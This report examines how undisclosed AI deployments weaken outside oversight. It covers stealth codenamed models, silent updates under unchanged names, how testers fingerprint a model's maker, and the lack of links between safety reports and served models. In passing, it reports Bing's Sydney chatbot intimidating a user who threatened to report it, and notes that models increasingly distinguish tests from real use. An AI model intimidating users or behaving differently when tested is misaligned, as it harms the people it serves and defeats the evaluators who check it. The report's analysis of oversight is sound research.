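# Whether quiet deployment of AI capabilities helps or harms outside oversight

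## What quiet deployment is and what outside oversight needs

Quiet deployment means putting an AI model into real use without disclosing, at the time, at least one of four things: that the model is in use, who made it, what it can do, or that it has changed. The developers in question are mostly the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They can have commercial reasons for keeping quiet, and sometimes safety reasons. The practice matters because people outside those companies help find out what the models can do, and they can only examine what they know about and can access.

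That work is outside oversight, the scrutiny of a developer's models by regulators, independent evaluators, researchers, journalists or the public. Much of it is a search for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled. A standard example is finding and exploiting software flaws. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of California's law on the largest AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. For an incident to count, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

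Such abilities are not always obvious even to the company that trained the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

### How a model reaches its users

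A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights on servers they control and let other people send requests to the model. The most familiar way to do this is through the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT. Companies can also buy access to an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. They can then build the model into their own products, and the people who use those products may never learn which model they are using.

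Developers often release a model through several channels. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI gave selected organisations access first and said that paying ChatGPT users, the OpenAI API and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon would follow within days. Other models are available only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Models overview* listed Claude Mythos Preview, a model for defensive cybersecurity work, as available by invitation only.

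The last route is internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff or systems use the model, often before any customer does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". It also quotes OpenAI on its researchers' use of Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases.

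California law would not count any of that as deployment, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. The broader sense, which covers any real use, including use by the developer's own staff, suits the question of oversight better, because a model that writes code or generates training data for its successors can do damage before it has any customers.

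Whether a deployment is quiet depends on who knows about the model, which is separate from who can use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Claude Mythos Preview was closed to nearly everyone, but Anthropic described it on a public page. A model offered under a codename is still quiet even if anyone can try it.

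### What can stay hidden

The simplest way for a developer to hide that a model is in use is to use it only internally. A developer can also release a stealth model, which it offers to users under a codename to hide who made it.

A developer can hardly hide what a model does from the people using it, but it can withhold what it knows about the model's limits. Developers usually publish that knowledge in a system card, which describes a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The contents vary a lot. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, complained in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that readers of such documents struggle to tell whether a developer is being deliberately vague or doesn't know something.

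The fourth thing is change, since developers adjust models after release. A silent update is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the developer does not disclose for a named version and date. An update can keep the model's name without being silent. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026 without renaming it, but posted a dated public notice.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much developers tell the public. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, including the stages of a model's release, its main distribution channels, its change log, and the outside products that use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may be because the team rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But most of the companies scored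 in both years also fell, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37, and some had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

### What an outsider needs

To find a dangerous capability and do something about it, an outsider has to know that the model exists, get access to it, know which version the developer tested, and be free to publish or report what they find.

Outside oversight depends heavily on knowing that a model exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Most assessors therefore cannot assess a model that appears in neither.

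Outside testers can have different degrees of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further.

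Depth matters because a refusal is ambiguous. A model that declines to write a working attack program may be unable to do so, or it may be able but trained to decline. Someone using the public product often cannot tell which, and request limits may leave too few trials for a reliable statistic. A tester who has a version that does not refuse, with the safety filters off, can get much closer to finding the most the model can do. The main concern is a false negative, in which the tester misses a capability the model has. Testers also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

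A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded that the alias gpt-5.6 sent requests to gpt-5.6-sol.

A model's name may not show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while the similarly named claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. The weights behind a fixed identifier don't change, but the safety filters and other systems around the model can, and Anthropic acknowledges that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

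A safety report is only as good as its link to the model people are using. A chain of custody lets outsiders check that the model on the server is the one in the safety report. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for one at nine API providers. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had tested, and not for every result. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to match an API response to the evaluation that supposedly describes it. A single rater scored the providers from public documents and a co-author audited the evidence, so individual scores could be slightly off. The finding that no provider had a chain of custody is harder to dispute, because a deliberate search for counterexamples found none.

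The last requirement is freedom to publish. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had contract terms that restricted, or could plausibly restrict, benchmarking (systematic testing of a model's performance). Of the six, only Cohere banned it outright; the others had broader clauses against building competing products. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions a proposed remedy, safe-harbour agreements that would protect good-faith evaluators from lawsuits and from losing their accounts.

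To see how each of these can fail, suppose a developer called Corvid has a model that can break into the control software of water plants. A security researcher, Ines, would recognise the danger if she saw it.

- Corvid uses the model only among its own engineers. Ines has never heard of it, so she does not look.
- Corvid then licenses the model to a company that sells a customer-service assistant. Ines learns of this and tries the assistant, but it refuses everything outside billing questions and cuts her off after fifty messages.
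- Corvid opens an API. Ines gets the model to produce a working attack, while the system card reports weak hacking skills for "Corvid 4", with no snapshot named. A week later the attack no longer works. Either the card was wrong or the model changed, and she cannot show which.
- Ines repeats the work on a fixed snapshot and documents everything. Corvid's terms forbid benchmarking, its lawyers write to her, and she keeps the result in a drawer.

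In all four versions the water plants are equally exposed. What differs is how close anyone outside Corvid came to warning them.

### Who is looking

The term "outsiders" covers people in very different positions. The general public sees products and announcements. Independent researchers see the same things and can interpret them better, but they usually have the same accounts and contract terms as any customer. Regulators can receive documents that nobody else gets. Contracted inspectors, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, may get access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, on terms they negotiate with the company they inspect.

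A deployment can therefore be hidden from one group and visible to another. In California, for example, SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. The law exempts those summaries from public records requests. So an official can have a document about a model's risks while journalists and academics don't know the model exists. Because that document is the developer's summary of its own assessment, it meets the need to know about the model but not the need to test it.

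Contracted inspectors can get deep access, but Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. When a model is released under a codename, thousands of strangers may be using it while a regulator that hasn't been told who developed it doesn't know which company to contact.

### The two rival claims

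One view holds that quiet deployment removes the observers who find hazards that testing before release can miss. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. If so, much of the evidence will appear only once people use the model, and the more people who know what they are looking at, the sooner someone will notice. Secrecy also leaves the developer to assess its own model.

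The opposing view is that low publicity limits misuse, imitation and racing, while developers privately inform the overseers who need to know. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more disclosure on the whole, grant that news of a big shift of computing power towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own programmes, and that details of safeguards could help attackers bypass them. They propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends gradual release to a few selected customers, because the developer then has time to find faults and can withdraw the model with little disruption. This supports keeping deployments small, but a small deployment can still be widely publicised.

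Much of the disagreement is about whether many shallow inspections work better than a few deep ones. If each of *n* outsiders has an independent chance *p* of spotting a hazard, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 outsiders with a 0.2% chance each, that is about 86%, compared with 60% for a hypothetical inspection team. These numbers are invented, and independence is the weakest assumption. If a single safety filter hides the ability from all 1,000 outsiders, they all miss it, and one inspector who can switch the filter off is more useful than all of them.

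Evidence for the first view would be cases where people with ordinary access found a dangerous capability that the developer and its inspectors had missed or not disclosed, or where a hazard went unnoticed for months because few people knew about the model. Evidence for the second would be cases where publicity led attackers or rivals to act, and where overseers who learned of a model in private found real problems and got them fixed. Charnock and colleagues describe a partial example of private inspection working. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, which he could not have examined through public access to a chatbot, and found several new vulnerabilities.

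Anyone can count the flaws that outsiders find and publish, but there may be no public record of a flaw that an inspector finds under a confidentiality agreement and the developer then fixes. A hazard that they both miss leaves no trace until it does harm.

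## Models offered under a codename or inside another company's product

People who use a model under a codename, or inside another company's product, can see what it does but can't connect it to a developer, a version or a set of safety tests. As a result, their observations often lead to no follow-up.

### The chatbot in Bing

On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. It had become rude after she compared it to a robot. When she threatened to report it, she wrote, it replied, "You cannot report me to anyone." It added that no one would listen to her or believe her (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*).

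According to Semafor, a customer service representative answering questions on a forum didn't understand a user's problem and asked whether it had to do with Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The problem was with a chat feature that Microsoft was testing in Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely.

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a new Bing with a built-in chatbot, at first for a limited set of users. Within days people were posting hostile replies from it, and it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services at Microsoft, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". On February 20, 13 days after the launch, Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic pointed to Gupta's complaint, which was by then 89 days old.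 Schmidt wrote that Microsoft seemed to have tried the chatbot in India and Indonesia before bringing it to the United States. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies Gupta posted were genuine, though they resemble the ones US users got in February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. If the replies were genuine, Gupta found the fault without special access or technical skill and reported it publicly in roughly the right place. But hardly anyone outside Microsoft knew the chatbot existed. Once the product was famous, someone with no connection to the company found her post in less than two weeks.

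It took much longer to learn which model Microsoft had been testing in India. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson described Sydney as a chat feature "based on earlier models" that the company began testing there in late 2020. The next month Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 itself on Bing users in India in 2022.

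Their article also says that the test bypassed a safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly set up to review AI systems before release. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. OpenAI's leadership reportedly wasn't told at the time. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting where chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. These details are not fully consistent, since somebody at OpenAI must have known about the plan in order to advise against it. Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw had told The New York Times that the India tests did not involve GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

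The safety board was not new at that point. In an account of its safety policies for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021. It said the board reviewed models before their first release or downstream deployment, including by looking for what they could do, and that GPT-4 had gone through this review. Both this account and The New Yorker's report can be true if the review came after the Indian test. But Microsoft did not mention in its passage on the board that any test had gone ahead without the review, so a British official who read it would have had no reason to ask about one.

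A board like this is a form of private oversight in which two companies check each other. When the public doesn't know about a deployment, private checks are the only ones left. If The New Yorker is right, this check failed, and nobody using Bing in India could have noticed. It is still unclear whether the model that insulted Gupta was GPT-4 or one of its predecessors.

### Codenames on OpenRouter

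Many stealth releases happen on OpenRouter, which gives developers a single interface to models run by many companies. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 there under the name Quasar Alpha, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. In 2026, several Chinese companies did the same with their models.

Pony Alpha appeared in February. Some users guessed it was DeepSeek's next model, Grok, or a version of Claude. Others noticed that its responses sometimes identified it as GLM, the model family of the Beijing company Z.ai, then known as Zhipu. Zhipu confirmed that Pony Alpha was part of its GLM-5 system.

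Hunter Alpha, in March, was harder to identify. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* examined the theory that it came from DeepSeek. The chatbot described itself as a Chinese model and gave the same training cutoff date as DeepSeek's own chatbot. One engineer thought its style of reasoning was the strongest sign. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmarks, disagreed because the model handled text differently from DeepSeek's existing systems. He was right, as RTHK (2026) reported that Xiaomi had claimed Hunter Alpha as an early internal test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro. The head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, used to work at DeepSeek, which may or may not explain some of the resemblance. In August, five months after Xiaomi came forward, the newsletter *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still credited Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek.

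Ox Alpha was the biggest of the three. It appeared on August 20 on OpenRouter and in OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, which offered it free for a week with almost no usage limits. Z.ai identified itself as the developer on August 26, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026), and launched the model as GLM-5.3-Flash. OpenRouter's *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026) page confirms that Z.ai made it.

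Usage figures for these models count tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* gives the final figure for Hunter Alpha. Three days before the reveal, the figure was 160 billion tokens.

| Codename | Maker and released name | Listed in 2026 | Days until the maker came forward | Reported usage on OpenRouter |
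|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | Zhipu, GLM-5 | February 6 | 5 | over 40 billion tokens on the first day (Hugging Face) |
| Hunter Alpha | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | March 11 | 7 | over 1 trillion tokens by the reveal (TechRepublic) |
| Ox Alpha | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | August 20 | 6 | about 23.2 trillion tokens in the week to August 25 (Yicai Global) |

A week is short, but the makers in these cases came forward, and such cases are the easiest to document. A later stealth listing from OpenRouter (2026), for a model named Crouton Alpha, shows more than a trillion tokens of use with the maker still anonymous.

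During the anonymous week, users had little information about the models. Hunter Alpha's profile gave its size, a trillion parameters, and how much text it could take in at once. For Ox Alpha, OpenRouter's *Stealth* (2026) page had a few lines about coding and "sustained agentic work", plus some terms about data. Nobody could look up a system card without knowing whose model it was. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026), no public leaderboard had posted a result by August 23. After Z.ai identified itself as the developer, many scores from outside testers appeared on OpenRouter's page for the model, including 20% on a benchmark named CyberOffense. This was partly because more time had passed, but testing organisations can also add a model to their lists more easily when it has a name.

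The missing documents could have mattered in this case. On August 14 Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3, a model in the same family as Ox Alpha. Because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, Z.ai had said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking hardened software, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor. During this safety review, Z.ai was giving away anonymous access to Ox Alpha. The scores don't directly measure Ox Alpha's abilities, and Ox Alpha is less than half the size of GLM-5.3. Z.ai also didn't break its own policy, since it was withholding only GLM-5.3's weights and was already selling access to the model. Still, users who wanted to know whether the warning about GLM-5.3 applied to Ox Alpha first had to guess that the two were related.

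The data terms were also confusing. According to Hunter Alpha's page, the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model. Ox Alpha's page on OpenRouter said that the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them, while OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous previews allowed training. OpenCode advertised that its unnamed provider kept nothing. Users could not check any of these claims. SiliconANGLE pointed out that companies were sending their code to a provider that might turn out to be Zhipu, which the US government had put on its Entity List, an export-control blacklist, in January 2025. Anyone who tests such a model for dangerous abilities also sends the test questions to an unknown company. If that company trains on them, the model may later do well on the test without being any safer.

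### How testers guess the maker

Most of the guessing relied on tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers build their own, and two tokenizers will often cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Because providers charge by the token, an API normally reports how many tokens each request used, so a tester can send the same odd piece of text to a mystery model and several known ones and compare the counts.

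凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026) reports a comparison in which a user ran 11 such probes on ten models. One string of numbers came to 98 tokens on DeepSeek's model and 29 on both GLM and Ox Alpha. Ox Alpha matched GLM on all 11 probes and matched no other company's model on more than four.

The developer Ben Davis sent the same 25 prompts to Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3, the Chinese journalist 李 reported in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*. Ox Alpha's reported token count was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's for every prompt, which is what one would expect if the provider puts the same hidden text in front of every request. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* found that Ox Alpha did have hidden instructions, which included describing its maker as undisclosed.

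Error messages are another clue, because their wording and structure vary by provider and they show which inputs a model rejects. Ox Alpha refused audio in the same way as an earlier GLM model that could process images, while Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5, the main rival candidate, accepted it. Davis also found that Ox Alpha and the earlier GLM model used the same number of tokens for each of four test videos. He said he was 99% sure that Ox Alpha came from Z.ai.

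Others were less sure. One reading of the token counts suggested that the model used cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer, which led some people to guess that it was Microsoft's next model. By the weekend, according to The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers*, people had lost confidence in every theory. Davis was right, but before August 26 an outsider would have had trouble telling whether that analysis was better than the one pointing to Microsoft.

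Even a perfect match with a known model's responses does not prove an anonymous model's identity. A developer known as unclecode wrote a tool that sends nine probes to an anonymous model and compares the responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four token counts. He warned in the tool's documentation that matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because a company can run two different models on the same systems.

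Two companies can share a tokenizer as well. Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, so anyone can train that model further and release the result, and the new model will normally keep the old tokenizer. This is common practice. Harvey, a company that makes AI for law firms, built its Tenet model on the published weights of Kimi K3. Suppose a tester is trying to decide between two explanations for a match, that Z.ai made the mystery model (*Z*) or that another company built it on GLM (*B*). By Bayes' rule,

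odds of *Z* over *B* after the match = odds before × P(match | *Z*) / P(match | *B*).

Both probabilities are close to 1, so the match hardly changes the odds. It rules out companies that have nothing to do with GLM, but it can't distinguish between the remaining explanations. Testers had to use circumstantial evidence to do that. Z.ai had previewed a model anonymously before, and GLM-5.3 had switched to a new, more restricted set of options on OpenRouter two days before Ox Alpha appeared there with almost the same set.

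An outside tester who correctly guesses that a model comes from Z.ai still doesn't know which version it is or what safety tests it went through, and can't make Z.ai answer questions about a model it hasn't acknowledged. Developers also try to make the guessing harder. In Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), OpenRouter's team describes spending a day disguising an unreleased OpenAI model, which expert users recognised anyway. Statistical tests that compare a model's answers, rather than its token counts, can get closer to identifying a particular version.

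### Who knows the model and who sees the misuse

In a documented example, OpenCode ran on an undisclosed model during that week in August. Several parties stood between the model and the user, and each had different information.

Z.ai knew what the model was and what its own tests had found, but it knew much less about the users. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), in a version dated a few weeks after the Ox Alpha preview, an anonymous provider receives each user's content with a hashed identifier, a scrambled code in place of a name, and must agree not to identify the users. This protects users' privacy, but a developer who sees someone trying to build malware can't tell who it is.

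OpenRouter knows both the provider and its users' accounts, and it may withhold the provider's name from users at the provider's request. But it didn't build the model, so it presumably knows only what the provider chooses to tell it about the dangers. OpenCode must have dealt with the provider too, since it advertised the provider's capacity and retention policy without naming it. Other coding tools sent requests to Ox Alpha through OpenRouter, and their makers may have known no more than their users did. The programmer using the model could see what it did on a real computer but knew nothing else about it.

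Suppose one person uses three of these products to develop an attack on a hospital network, making a few innocent-looking requests in each. Each product's maker sees at most a third of the requests. The developer receives all of them, but without names and possibly under three different codes. OpenRouter could connect the accounts if it had a reason to look. Legal duties do little to help connect the requests. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks, but here the developer can't identify the user. An outsider who spots the problem can write only to OpenRouter, which can forward the message and suspend an account.

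The chain in the Bing case was shorter. OpenAI had built the model, and Microsoft had the users and their complaints. The joint safety board was the one place where they were supposed to pool their knowledge before a release, so bypassing it would have breached procedure and also kept that knowledge divided. Knowledge was also divided within Microsoft, where the people running the test knew about Sydney but the representative reading the complaint about it did not.

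European companies also can't sign the contract that data protection law requires if a model's provider is anonymous. The Next Web notes that the contract must be with a named processor, meaning the firm that handles the personal data.

### What anonymous previews are good for

One reasonable argument for codenames is that people judge a model differently when they know who made it, and a blind test removes that bias. Reuters describes stealth launches as an industry-wide way of getting unbiased feedback. The Next Web criticized Ox Alpha's data terms but still considers stealth launches a legitimate way to benchmark a model. A preview also shows whether the servers can handle demand. Z.ai used Ox Alpha to test a cluster of Chinese-made chips under heavy traffic for the first time.

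Anonymity doesn't remove every bias, and it also attracts attention. Davis first ran Ox Alpha on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and scored it at 80%, compared with 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He warned that ten tasks were too few to trust, but the score spread anyway. When he ran the full benchmark, Ox Alpha roughly matched a mid-level setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

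Defenders also argue that a preview exposes a model to a huge number of testers before its official launch. The usage figures are huge, but Yicai Global points out that they count tokens, not people or requests. Most users also had free access to a good coding model and used it to write code, not to test for anything dangerous. If a given user has almost no chance of noticing a dangerous capability, adding more users helps less than one would expect from the token counts. Anything users find by accident goes into the maker's logs, where other outsiders can't see it.

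The Bing test is the best evidence on both sides. After Roose's conversation, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He was probably right. Gupta's complaint supports him, because it shows that an ordinary user in a quiet trial had run into the same behaviour months before the launch. The trial was also small and limited to a few markets, so the chatbot insulted fewer people. But Microsoft didn't take in what its testers had told it, and outsiders who might have pressed the company about it didn't know the trial existed.

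Developers could keep most of the benefit of a blind test with less loss of oversight. A developer using a codename can still tell a regulator privately that the model is its own. It could also publish safety test results under the codename, so that users of Ox Alpha, for instance, would have known how good it was at hacking without knowing who built it. The results might contain clues to the maker, but users were already naming Z.ai within a day of Ox Alpha's release, so there was little secrecy left to protect.

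## Changes behind an unchanged model name, and how outsiders test for them

A provider can change a model, or the software around it, without changing the model's name, so users may not know exactly which system is answering them. If the provider doesn't disclose the change, its safety report may describe a system that nobody uses any more, and outsiders can only look for the change in the system's answers.

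### What can change

The most obvious change is to the weights, since a provider can train a model further or replace it with a newer one. Abraham and Bucknall found from DeepSeek's public release notes that the name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A customer who didn't read the notes could not have told from the name that the model had changed.

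Providers can also store the same weights with less numerical precision. This technique, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, says it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Groq, another host, serves the same weights but doesn't disclose the precision.

The system prompt, the instructions that the provider puts before every conversation, can also change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

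Safety filters are usually separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new filter and the same weights, according to company documentation cited in *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026). Filters also vary by seller. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same model may refuse a request in one place and answer it in the other.

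Routing determines which server or model handles a request. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but the old name kept working.

Routing can also go wrong by accident. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that three technical faults made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One of them sent some requests to the wrong servers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that the problems affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Anthropic admitted that its staff had taken too long to notice the problems, which it couldn't disclose until it knew about them.

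Finally, a provider can give a model new tools, such as web search or a program for running code. A model that could previously only describe an attack on a computer system might then be able to carry out parts of it.

These changes affect the search for dangerous capabilities in different ways. The weights mostly determine what a model can do, the system prompt and the filter affect how much of that an outsider can get it to do, and the tools affect how much it can do without help. Abraham and Bucknall argue that governance rules mainly cover the weights, although many changes happen in the software around them.

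### Matching a safety report to a running model

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026) measures how well the public could follow such changes. It has 29 questions about nine companies that sell access to their own models, and another four about seven hosts, which run models from several developers. The nine companies averaged 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI got the most, 23 out of 37, and Meta got the fewest, 8. With only one rater, small differences between companies' scores don't mean much.

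As described earlier, none of the nine has a full chain of custody from its safety report to its API. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, and only in part. Some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest result from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but the scores don't describe the specific model customers get.

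OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify the snapshot behind each score, even though OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An outside tester who gets a much worse result than the card reports has the same problem Ines had with Corvid 4.

Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but these mostly record launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, and two point out changes that matter for safety. Chatbot users get even less information than API customers, because none of the seven companies that run a chatbot says which dated snapshot it is using.

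The practice of Replicate, one of the seven hosts, suggests that tying a report to a specific model is feasible. Replicate identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the files. Any change to the files produces a different code. Because Replicate keeps old versions available, a tester can write down the code and request exactly the same version months later. A developer could put such a code in a system card without revealing the model's weights.

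The tester would still have to trust the host to run the version it says it is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, discuss avoiding this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can confirm which code and weights it is running. Users then rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the model's provider. When they ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, it produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to start answering. These slowdowns are modest, but the test used one chip and a much smaller model than a frontier developer runs. The provider also has to agree to use this method, and outsiders need a published hash to compare against.

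Together, these two techniques could provide most of a chain of custody, so the gap in the Scorecard seems to come more from what companies choose to offer than from technical limits.

### An audit repeated a year later

The missing link wouldn't matter much if models hardly changed after testing. Facchini, at the Technical University of Munich, checked how much they change by running the same audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 API calls in total.

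The audit tested for bias, not dangerous capabilities. Each model played a venture capital investor, using a startup pitch and a profile of the founder to decide whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, which gave 216 profiles. Each run presented every profile to a model 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls.

Facchini first tested four models in September 2025. A year later, only one was still available in the same way:

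| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down on June 1, 2026 |
| mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it on May 31, 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI withdrew it from the service Facchini had used on May 14, 2026 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | OpenAI still served it, but in October 2026 announced that it would shut it down in January 2027 |

The last of these is the most interesting because its dated name refers to a fixed snapshot. Facchini sent it the same prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. In both years it favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. In 2025 it also gave more money to founders with French names than to those with White American names, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations that fell to zero in 2026.

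Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years (p = 0.005), and a difference this large would be rare if nothing had changed. However, the test treats each founder name as one unit, and there were only 36 names. At that level, no single effect changed significantly after correction for multiple testing. The results are evidence of a change in the overall pattern, but they don't support a strong conclusion about the French names.

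Facchini admits several other weaknesses. The 2025 responses didn't record which model had answered, so the only evidence of its identity is the code that sent the requests. The outputs can't show whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed how it ran it. OpenAI says its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can affect a model's output, which would be an innocent explanation. Facchini also repeated each model's run only once, five weeks later, so nobody knows how much the results normally vary. The gpt-4.1 repeat closely matched the previous run, but Claude Fable 5.1 shifted noticeably over the same period under an unchanged name, and Facchini can't say whether that was a real change or noise. Facchini also formed the main hypotheses after the first two rounds of data.

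This is weak evidence that a pinned snapshot drifted, and much stronger evidence that audits go out of date simply because companies retire the models. OpenAI and Mistral had both stated a notice period of six months for models like these, but both gave about three. Yet New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, across five developers. Facchini concludes that the bias is shared by the whole class of models, while an audit result applies only to one model on one date. Dangerous capabilities may also persist across models. If one model is good at finding software flaws, its successor probably will be too, so an old warning remains somewhat useful. A reassuring result is less likely to hold, because the next version may be better at hacking or have weaker safeguards.

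### How to test for a change

Facchini's audit was expensive, and it tested for one kind of bias. An outsider who wants to monitor many models needs a more general test that shows whether anything has changed.

It isn't enough to ask the same question twice and compare the answers, because models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random they are, but even the lowest setting doesn't guarantee identical answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various APIs and to their own copies of the same models, with the random choice switched off. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A tester therefore has to compare two collections of answers and ask whether both could have come from the same source:

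1. Choose a fixed set of prompts.
2. Send each prompt several times and save the answers.
3. Do the same at a later date, with the same settings.
4. Measure how different the two collections are.
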